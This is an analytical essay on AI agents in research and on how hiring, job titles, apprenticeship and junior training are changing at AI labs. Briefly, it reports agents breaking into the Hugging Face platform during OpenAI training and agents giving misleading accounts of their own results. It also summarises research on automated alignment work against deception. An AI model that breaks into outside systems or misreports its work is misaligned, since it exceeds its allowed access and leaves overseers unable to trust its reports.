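Both the researchers and the models could have done better with more effort. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little written reasoning and couldn't search the web.

Agreement with experts also doesn't prove that an idea will work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computer science with what researchers in each area went on to do. The models were fairly good at finding the directions people were working in, but much worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI ones were less likely to succeed. The proposals that no human paper shared got the worst reviews, which suggests that the models didn't differ from the community because they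 had better ideas.

In political science, models seem to have the opposite weakness. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. The two results may not conflict, since it is easier to notice what everybody is working on than to find a better question than a leading scholar did. Models may also do better at study design because a design can look excellent on paper, whereas a machine-learning method has to work when somebody runs it.

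### Problems with a clear score

AI agents have beaten experienced researchers on tasks where a benchmark measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. The paper reports that the best method reduced the bad behaviour on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen.

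Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both worked at all and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. But agents are useful because they can make repeated attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150.

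Another of their experiments challenges Clark more directly. In thirty runs the agents started from an experienced researcher's idea, and in another thirty they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human directions, which is close to what Clark said his colleague does with nine, didn't help either. The agents' ideas didn't become more varied as they worked, so Clark may be right that agents without direction become formulaic, but that didn't hurt their results on these problems.

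People still made an important choice by picking the benchmarks. When agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, instead of three to five that measured the same behaviour in different ways, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate judgement from coding. It uses eight new research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test could only propose experiments and read the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked on the same problems with the same coding model and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

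Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgement by how much computing it saves. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. By the same measure, in the hypothetical lab, 1,000 experiments at a 3% success rate yield as many successes as 1,500 at 2%, so the better lead has the same effect as 50% more chips.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, so it typically matched the best expert in under half the time. It cost $282 per attempt, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Anthropic's job advertisements for juniors also fell most steeply after December 2025, so models may have become good enough to replace some junior work at about the time they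 began to catch up with seniors.

Several details make this less alarming for senior researchers:

- The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how quickly they got there, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't sped up.
- When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few problems this could be chance, and the experts had worked with the scores visible, so the comparison is unfair to the models. But research at a lab rarely comes with a reliable score.
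- The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which is the mistake that makes a lead believe in a rise from 61% to 62%.
- Each problem needed one chip and gave quick, clear feedback. Experiments at a lab can occupy thousands of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no genuinely new idea. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. None contained a new invention either, so the result does not show a limit specific to the models. A 40-hour exercise is probably the wrong place to look for new inventions.

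### Pay and competition for researchers

AI labs behave as if the judgement of a few people were extremely valuable. In June 2025 Meta, whose latest models had disappointed, agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" group. Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a small number of leadership roles had attracted such offers and that the sums weren't simply signing bonuses. That summer the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years.

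Deitke would fall into the youngest age group in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so age is a poor guide to what Meta was paying for. Meta presumably judged him on the well-regarded models he had helped to build and the startup he had co-founded.

The bidding also came too early to be evidence that agents had raised anyone's productivity. As late as November 2025, METR put the time horizon of a leading coding model at under three hours, and the sharp improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured began the following month. Scarcity explains the offers better. Few people had led the training of a leading model, because few companies had trained one, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted those people at once.

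The size of the labs' budgets matters too. Meta planned to spend $66–72 billion in 2025 on data centres and other capital. Deitke's reported package comes to about $62 million a year, less than 0.1% of that. A company spending so much on chips can justify such a salary for someone who helps it use them slightly better. The reasoning is the same as in the 2% and 3% example, but here the extra experiments come from buying more chips and don't require agents.

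More recent figures are less dramatic and probably more useful. Around the end of 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that share-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That average covers every level and department, so it suggests intense competition for staff in general. It doesn't show that labs pay more for judgement than they used to, and share-based pay also rises with the company's valuation. The ADP records can't show this either, because they include only base salaries.

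If agents are making senior researchers more productive, their pay should rise most where labour had limited progress, such as in safety research on small models, and least in teams short of chips. I know of no public pay data for this comparison. The gains for seniors that He and colleagues found don't answer the question either, because the study measured code, not research.

### Targets for automated researchers

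In autumn 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's own data are mixed. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Agents had also become more successful at tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition, since an intern also needs help, but it doesn't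 suggest that the system can work alone for several days. OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether the system met it.

The second target is much harder, since a researcher would have to make at least some of the choices. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, but it also says in the same report that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

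Other labs have been vaguer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. Google has formal thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that Google listed both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. Anthropic has likewise decided that its newest model hasn't crossed the company's threshold, though Mowshowitz disputes this.

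Safety problems may delay all of these plans. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules when the company announced its progress.

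### Will agents take over senior work next?

The judgement of senior AI researchers may not stay valuable if AI can do more of their work. In his newsletter, *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote that AI systems had become good enough to automate a major component of AI research, and that they increasingly wrote the tests and checked the code too. In the online shop, checking code was a senior engineer's job. At OpenAI, several teams held regular sessions where researchers sought expert help with failing experiments. Attendance dropped in 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions.

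Labs could also start training models for research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn think the improvement so far may be a by-product of models getting better in general. If a lab can score judgement as cheaply as they did, it can reward a model for good judgement, much as labs did with coding.

frmsaul (2026) takes the opposing view in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, arguing that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving and why, and that automating the rest would free them to do it. The experiments fit this view quite well. Agents did best when people had picked several good benchmarks, did worse without a score, and failed when they had to decide for themselves whether a question had been answered. They also gave misleading accounts of their own results, and as long as that continues, people who can catch the errors will be more valuable.

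I find this convincing for the next year or two and less so after that. Choosing goals is hard to score, so models may learn it slowly, but the same seemed true of designing experiments until recently. The human advantage also has to be large enough to matter. Researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion, so their judgement isn't a very high standard for models to match.

Accountability is a reason to keep senior researchers even if AI's judgement becomes better than theirs. A company's board, its customers and the courts will want a person to answer for a decision to train or release a model, even if an AI recommended it. Mandatory safety rules of the kind Pachocki wants might require this. But answering for decisions takes far fewer people than making all of them. If each lead at the hypothetical lab signs off the work of a hundred agents instead of ten researchers,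 people still do the job, but the lab may need fewer leads unless it runs many more experiments, which it can't do if it is short of chips.

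## How are recruitment and job titles changing at AI labs?

At Anthropic, someone responsible for a training run can have the same job title as a new graduate, so outsiders can't track a lab's shift towards senior staff from job titles. Changes in recruitment are easier to see. AI can now pass many of the tests that labs have used to identify talented people with little experience, and some of Anthropic's newest programmes for newcomers are for people who are already senior in another field.

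### Member of Technical Staff

The title "member of technical staff" is much older than the AI industry. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, gave it to its scientists and engineers for decades, and Xerox used it at its research centre PARC. The computer scientist Alan Kay, who had worked at PARC, suggested it to OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider article.

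In *Join the team*, a careers page from mid-2025, Anthropic explained that its research and engineering hires all share the title "member of technical staff" and that all its papers have engineers among the authors. But it advised engineers to apply as engineers, because they would do much better in those interviews. xAI also uses the shared title, while Google DeepMind has kept separate titles, such as research scientist and research engineer, along with Google's numbered grades.

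The word "staff" causes some confusion. At most large technology companies, a staff engineer is one grade above a senior engineer, but a member of technical staff is somebody with a technical job. A staff engineer who leaves Google for OpenAI gets the same title as colleagues several grades lower. Some executives have taken the title too. The chief technology officer of Workday, an HR software company, gave up that title to become a member of technical staff at Anthropic. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, was Anthropic's chief product officer until 2026, when he became a member of technical staff in the group that works on Claude Code.

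The best-known figures on the title come from an analysis of 1,680 Anthropic engineers' résumés by the talent lead at Fonzi AI, a recruitment company. About 80% of the engineers reportedly had the title. SuanNi reports in *Anthropic's Talent Profile* that most of them also had at least twelve years' experience, typically at companies such as Google and Meta. The analyst could learn this only from career dates, because the title doesn't show how experienced someone is. The twelve-year figure also depends on whether a doctorate counts as experience, which matters a lot because Anthropic estimates on its careers page that about half its technical staff have one.

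Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. They could see this change because they work there. A researcher who sorts online profiles into junior and senior jobs by title would miss it, because junior and senior hires are both listed as "member of technical staff." The researcher would also miss promotions, because people keep the title as they move up the grades.

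Visa records can help show how senior an AI lab's staff are. A US employer that sponsors a worker for an H-1B visa must report the job title and wage to the Department of Labor, and journalists have used these filings to report what members of technical staff earn. Many filings also include one of four wage levels, which rise with the experience the job requires. A shift towards the upper levels would be decent evidence that a lab's staff had become more senior. But the filings cover only foreign workers on that visa, and they leave out pay in shares.

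Job advertisements do not always show how senior a role is. Anthropic's *Join our team*, a list of vacancies from April 2026, includes a "Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools" and a "Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team", but also a "Software Engineer, Safeguards" with no stated level. IGotAnOffer, which coaches people for interviews, found that Anthropic gives no minimum years of experience for most jobs. Westby and colleagues sorted software postings by the years of experience required, a method that would therefore not work for most of Anthropic's postings.

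### What the jobs involve

A research engineer builds and runs the software behind experiments. In the hypothetical lab with forty ideas, research engineers would turn the twelve chosen ideas into working training runs and find out why a run had crashed overnight. OpenAI has asked applicants for this job to be able to improve very large distributed machine-learning systems, write bug-free machine-learning code and understand the science behind the algorithms. That is a lot to expect of a new graduate, but it doesn't necessarily require years of AI experience, since about half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine-learning experience before joining.

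Research jobs are also a small share of those the labs advertise. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open jobs at the leading labs in March. Research jobs made up 12% of the total at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%.

In December 2026 Anthropic was looking for a product engineer to work on Claude agents that operate for long periods in real organisations, according to *Product Engineer, Finetuning at Anthropic*, a page on an interview-practice site. The engineer would work alongside the researchers improving the model, on everything from the user interface to the software that runs the agents. The skills listed include web development, prompting, agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and shipping to external users. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Can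 Make Up to $560,000*, reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wants engineers who also contribute to product decisions and design. Cherny also looks for people with self-driven weekend projects, which he calls "side quests", and a recent graduate can have plenty of these.

The forward-deployed engineer is the fastest-growing of these jobs. These engineers alternate between working inside a customer's team and working with their own company's product engineers (Orosz, 2025, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*). The data company Palantir pioneered the role and until 2016 had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers. Fore (2026) reports pay of more than $188,000 in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*. Denain and Hutcheson found that jobs helping customers adopt AI, including this one, rose within a year from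 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's. They think customers are struggling to make full use of the labs' products.

If an online shop bought agents from a lab, a forward-deployed engineer might spend a month connecting them to its order system. The engineer would talk to the warehouse staff, learn that they print labels early on Fridays, and record this where the agents could find it. Experience helps with this work, but so does a willingness to ask basic questions, so it could become a reasonable job for beginners.

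So far Anthropic has mostly sought to train people who already have jobs. Its *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) is a $100 million plan to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The first groups come from Accenture, Deloitte, Morgan Stanley and other large companies, and they keep working there.

Few of these advertisements mention skill in directing agents. The product engineer needs to know how to build agents, which is a different skill. The clearest demand for skill in directing them is in Anthropic's advertisement for a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a four-month post for specialists in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, who must already use Claude Code in their daily work. By contrast, the main technical requirement for the company's fellowships in AI safety and related fields is strong Python programming, according to the University of Southern California's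 engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026). I suspect Anthropic assumes that engineers use agents but wants to check that specialists in other fields do. This is only a handful of advertisements, though, and interviews may test the skill anyway.

### A test that kept breaking

Anthropic's performance engineers make software run faster on the specialised chips that train its models. From early 2024, applicants for the team took a test at home. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume, who leads part of the team's work, describes writing the test and having to redesign it repeatedly.

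Candidates had four hours to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. The chip could do many things at once but the program did only one at a time, so there was far more to improve than anyone could finish. Candidates could use AI, as they would at work. More than 1,000 people took the test, which helped Anthropic hire most of the team. Hume found it most useful for assessing people with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from their undergraduate degrees.

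By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by giving the whole test to Claude Code. Then Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume found where that model began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and cut the time limit to two hours, mainly to make scheduling easier. The new version lasted several months.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped because it concluded, as most people did, that the speed of the chip's memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best score any person had achieved in that time.

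Hume considered banning AI from the test but didn't want to, partly because he couldn't have enforced a ban and partly because people use AI in the job. He could also have required candidates to do much better than Claude does alone. But candidates spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is already ahead of them, so their best strategy might have been to let it work and watch.

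Hume first tried a new test problem based on one of the hardest optimisations he had done at Anthropic. Claude solved it, probably because engineers elsewhere had run into the same difficulty and written about it. He then turned to puzzles in a tiny, odd programming language unlike anything used in ordinary work, and Opus 4.5 failed. Early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work. Hume regrets that the new test is less realistic. The job now consists largely of hard debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying Claude's code, and he can't test those skills objectively in two hours.

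The best people, given unlimited time, still did much better than Opus 4.5 on the original test. But Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the puzzles may stop being useful too. Other companies have the same problem. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, from the AI company Elicit, describes how an engineer there wrote a new take-home task last year, which Opus 4.5 solved almost on the first attempt.

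### Coding interviews with AI allowed

In a coding interview, a candidate solves a small programming problem while an interviewer watches. Rieseberg stopped using these interviews for his team at Anthropic in October 2026. He had found them a weak but useful predictor of success, but now thinks a small web-programming exercise is no more useful than a quiz on assembly language, because Claude is better at both. *A proposal* (2026), a post on the blog Seldo.com, points out that many people have reported this as Anthropic's policy. The change applies only to the teams Rieseberg manages, and Anthropic's careers page still describes live coding for technical candidates, who may look things up but should know basic syntax.

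Other companies have kept the interview but added AI to it. According to *A proposal*, the design company Canva replaced its computer-science round in 2025 with one in which candidates must use AI, Meta did the same with one of its two on-site coding rounds, and Google is trying out similar interviews. At Meta, candidates work on a realistic program with several files and can use an AI chat window beside it. They complete three or four linked tasks, such as fixing a bug and then adding a feature. Some apparently pass without using the AI, so Meta may not yet be measuring how well people direct it.

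Elicit's interviewers think reviewing AI-written code has become an important skill, and they quickly notice when a candidate lacks it. The company has also met applicants who used live AI help to answer screening questions, and some who used AI filters to change their appearance on video.

*A proposal* suggests a different interview, in which one language model plays a customer with a muddled request and the candidate uses another model to build something. A good candidate works out what the customer needs, including the rules the customer forgot to mention. Every candidate would get the same exercise, which matters because structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues (2022) scored structured interviews at 0.42 and unstructured ones at 0.19, where 1 is perfect prediction.

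### Why broken tests hurt beginners most

*A proposal* argues that employers avoid hiring juniors partly because nobody knows how to tell which ones will be good at the new job.

Suppose one in ten graduate applicants would do very well in a job, compared with four in ten experienced applicants, who have a track record. A good test is passed by 80% of the strong candidates and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 graduates, 80 strong and 90 weaker ones pass, so a graduate who passes has a 47% chance of being strong. If AI lets everyone pass, that chance falls to 10%, compared with 40% for an experienced applicant.

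| Chance that the applicant is strong | Before any test | After passing a good test | After passing a test AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 10% | 47% | 10% |
| Experienced | 40% | 84% | 40% |

An employer that wants at least a one-in-three chance that a new hire will do well used to hire graduates who passed its hiring test. Now it hires only experienced people, even if AI hasn't changed how useful anyone would be in the job.

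Anthropic's advertisements for juniors fell most steeply after December 2025, a month after the release of the model that made Hume's second hiring test ineffective. I don't think the timing is strong evidence that losing the test caused the drop, because the same model also made agents better at junior work, and Hume's team soon had a new test. But if the difficulty of testing candidates did cause some of the decline, a better interview might reverse that part, which wouldn't be true if AI had simply replaced the work.

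With weaker hiring tests, employers may rely more on where people studied. *A proposal* cites findings by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that a growing share of new software graduates with jobs come from elite universities, and argues that this mostly rewards having rich parents. Anthropic tells applicants that it cares what they can do, not where they learned it, and advises them to put independent research or open-source work at the top of their résumés. Considering such work helps talented outsiders who have free time, but the work may be becoming a less reliable signal of ability, since an agent can now produce much of an impressive-looking project.

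Rieseberg advises juniors who have a job to show what they can do by choosing a goal that matters to the business and building a working prototype over a weekend, limited to one good idea. He thinks newcomers have an advantage because they haven't learned which things are supposedly impossible. When he joined the software company Notion, colleagues were sure that its chief executive would never allow people to download single pages for offline use, but nobody had asked the chief executive, and he didn't mind. This is a fair point against overvaluing experience, though it helps only people who have already been hired.

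### Fellowships, residencies and internships

Anthropic doesn't offer internships. Its main route for newcomers to research is the Anthropic Fellows Program, which began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows now spend four months on a project they choose from ideas that Anthropic researchers pitch, with about $15,000 of computing a month. According to Anthropic's latest call for applications, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at the company.

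Anthropic has also added other programmes. The Anthropic Residency, whose applications closed in November 2026, is for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers who want to move into AI. It doesn't require a machine learning background, since Anthropic thinks AI research increasingly depends on choosing the right questions, which experienced people from other quantitative fields can often do already. Claude Corps will teach 1,000 people early in their careers to use Claude and place them in American nonprofits (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Corps*, 2026). They don't need a degree (Constantin, *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, 2026).

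| Programme | For | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Strong Python programmers; no doctorate or AI experience needed | 4 months | Stipend |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellows | Doctorate-level specialists in philosophy, law, economics and similar fields | 4 months | $100,000–167,000 |
| Residency | Professors, technical founders, staff-level engineers | 6 weeks to 6 months | Equivalent to $350,000–500,000 a year |
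| Claude Corps | People early in their careers; no degree needed | 1 year | $85,000 |

Two of the four programmes are for people who are new to AI but have long training in another field, which a 22-year-old programmer lacks. Claude Corps takes beginners and, with 1,000 places, is much larger than the fellowship. But its fellows are employees of CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science, and spend the year helping other nonprofits use Claude. They may learn a great deal about an organisation's problems, as a forward-deployed engineer does, but they won't learn how to train a model, and many nonprofits probably have no senior engineer to teach them to build large systems.

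That leaves the original fellowship as the closest thing to a junior research job. If the 35% applies to all 200 fellows, about 70 have joined Anthropic. A rough estimate from the company's headcount is that its technical staff has grown by 1,250 since early 2025, so former fellows make up at most about 6% of the people it hired. That share isn't negligible, since juniors made up only 9% of technical hires in 2026. But some fellows have doctorates and probably join above the junior grades.

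Anthropic doesn't ask its fellows for credentials, but over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. Anyone who can do publishable research within four months, even with a good mentor, was probably already advanced when they started. The fellowship also lets Anthropic judge candidates on four months of real work, which reveals far more than two hours of puzzles. Like an internship, it doesn't promise a job at the end, whereas a junior engineer at an ordinary company gets a permanent post and a couple of years to become useful.

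The growth of Anthropic's fellows programme is a more hopeful sign. In an earlier call for applicants, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, the company reported that more than 40% of the first cohort had joined Anthropic and over 80% had written papers. Both shares have fallen since, but not by much given how far the programme has grown from its original plan for at most 15 people, and some recent fellows haven't had time to finish a paper. If only a few dozen newcomers in the world were good enough, the shares should have fallen much further. There seem to be many more capable people than the labs take in.

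It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the fellowship produces new researchers or selects people who would have become researchers anyway. The best evidence would come from comparing where fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place worked two years later. Anthropic must have the names, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

Other labs publish even less. OpenAI has run a residency for people from other fields, and Google DeepMind takes student interns, but I know of no figures for how many either lab later hires. MATS, an independent programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, is another way in for people no lab has picked yet. Companies outside the labs have gone much further. Shopify, for example, has expanded its internships from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

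## Where will future senior engineers come from?

Senior engineers start out as junior ones, so if companies keep hiring fewer beginners, the field will eventually run short of experienced people, unless AI does their work too. The labs' fellowships are far too small to make up the difference. Each company may still have good reasons to cut junior hiring, because a shortage would mostly hurt other companies.

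### Who pays for training

Suppose the online shop hires a graduate for $120,000 a year. Net of the time seniors spend explaining and reviewing, the graduate's work is worth $90,000 in the first year, $130,000 in the second and $170,000 in the third. The shop has lost $20,000 after two years and hopes to earn it back in the third. But by then the engineer is worth about as much to any other software company, and a rival that spent nothing on training can offer $165,000. Whether the shop matches the offer or loses the engineer, it recovers little of the $20,000.

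The economist Gary Becker identified this problem for general skills, which workers can take to another employer. Luis Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, explains that companies usually get around it by giving beginners routine work that pays for their training as it happens. A law firm can bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, so it loses little if the associate later leaves.

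Coding agents weaken this arrangement. If an agent can do most of the graduate's early tasks for a few dollars each, the graduate's work might be worth only $50,000 in the first year and $110,000 in the second. The trained engineer is as attractive to rivals as before, but the shop has lost $80,000 by the time they try to hire the engineer away. The companies might all be better off if they all trained juniors, but each saves money by leaving the training to the others.

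### Garicano and Rayo on apprenticeship

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models apprenticeship as an exchange of work for training. It assumes that trainees have no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work in return. In the model, AI raises the skill level at which trainees become useful, because they must outperform it, but it also increases what a fully trained person can produce. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

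Training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ratio of the ceiling to the floor exceeds *e*, about 2.72.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. A trainee works without pay and can leave at any time to earn whatever their knowledge is worth. The firm therefore has to teach fast enough that staying is always as good as leaving. If people discount future income at a rate r, the trainee's output must grow at rate r too. A trainee who ends up producing X after T years must then start at X × e^(−rT). Discounted back to the start, each year of the trainee's work is worth that same starting amount, so the firm gains:

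T × X × e^(−rT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. The firm gains most when the apprenticeship lasts 1/r years, where r is the discount rate. That is five years at the 20% rate used in the table. The trainee then starts at X/e, where X is the level of a fully trained engineer. If AI alone can work above that starting level, the firm has to start the trainee at AI's level, A, and training lasts only ln(X/A)/r years.

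| Output of a trained engineer | Output that AI can match alone | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 years | 184 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | 173 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 89 |
| 160 | 50 | 3.2 | 5.0 years | 294 |

A firm may keep training after the ratio falls below *e*. In the second row, its gain from training falls by only 6%. But if recruiting and teaching a trainee costs the firm 100, it stops training in the third row. In the last row, AI has made trained engineers so much more productive that the firm gains more from training than in any other row.

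The model does not describe software companies well, since they pay juniors well from the first day, and the ratio is hard to measure for engineers. But it shows why the outcome depends on whether AI raises the output of trained engineers faster than it replaces beginners' work.

### Who learns from whom

Automation can also slow the transfer of skills even when every graduate still finds a junior job, according to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025).

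In Ide's model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. A novice learns only by working with an expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices would like to work for the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future earnings and can't accept a wage below zero.

In one of Ide's illustrations, each expert's project needs 2.7 units of routine work. Machines do 1 unit and novices do the other 1.7, so each of the best experts trains 1.7 successors. Average skill rises from one generation to the next because the least skilled experts hire nobody and pass nothing on. If machines take over another 0.5 units, the best experts train only 1.2 successors each, and the novices they no longer need go to weaker experts who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone.

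Output had been growing by a factor of 1.7^0.5, or 1.30, each generation, and now grows by 1.2^0.5, or 1.10. Automation still raises output at first, because the machines are twice as productive as novices and more experts are working.

| Generations after the automation | Output, relative to no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

Ide's discount rate implies generations of about ten years, so the gain in this illustration disappears after three decades. The best experts have no reason to prevent this, because they don't share in the future earnings of the people they would have trained.

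Some changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If machines save experts enough supervision time to run more projects, the best experts may train more novices in total. New kinds of junior work have the same effect. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better, since hiring of young people in exposed jobs has fallen. The model leaves out novices learning from AI itself.

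There is little direct evidence on whether AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors. Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Related evidence suggests that such a shift would affect their development. Emanuel and colleagues found that younger engineers at a Fortune 500 company received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they shared an office with experienced colleagues. Oyer found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards.

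If startups hire the graduates whom large firms now turn away, total junior employment could look healthy while fewer graduates learn from the engineers who run the biggest systems.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

A hypothetical field has 100 senior engineers and loses 7% of them a year to retirement and other careers. After six years, 60% of juniors become senior and the rest leave the field. To replace the seven seniors it loses each year, the field needs about 12 new juniors a year (7 ÷ 0.6).

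Then employers cut their intake by 40%, to seven a year. (Copilot had an estimated effect of this size on junior software hiring at some large firms, but an entire field would probably cut less.) Seven juniors eventually become 4.2 new seniors a year. Once the smaller cohorts reach seniority, the number of seniors follows this rule:

seniors next year = 0.93 × seniors this year + 4.2

| Years after the cut | Juniors | Seniors |
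|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 6 | 42 | 100 |
| 11 | 42 | 88 |
| 16 | 42 | 79 |
| 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Eventually | 42 | 60 |

The number of seniors stays the same for six years while their share of the workforce rises from 59% to 70%, so the field looks more experienced just as it stops replacing its seniors. Similar rises in the senior share at Anthropic and at Pave's client companies are therefore not evidence that the supply of seniors is secure.

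The result depends heavily on the assumed 60% success rate. If employers could tell which juniors would succeed, they could hire only those seven and never have a shortage. But they can't, and AI has made their hiring tests less reliable. If the remaining juniors learn less than their predecessors and only half succeed, the number of seniors settles at 50.

### Does coding with AI teach less?

The best-known experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

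People who used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the test, and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and where Shen was a fellow. The assistant also didn't save a significant amount of time. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Reviewing an agent's code also requires debugging skill.

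Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may simply have been more curious.

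Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but only four of the 52 had one to three years of coding experience, and more than half had at least seven. So the study is better evidence about engineers learning an unfamiliar tool than about beginners.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 computer science students write short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% compared with 69%) but remembered less about them two days later (39% compared with 52%). They had taken in less to begin with and forgot no faster than the web search group. They also felt that only 45% of the code was their own, compared with 81% in the web search group.

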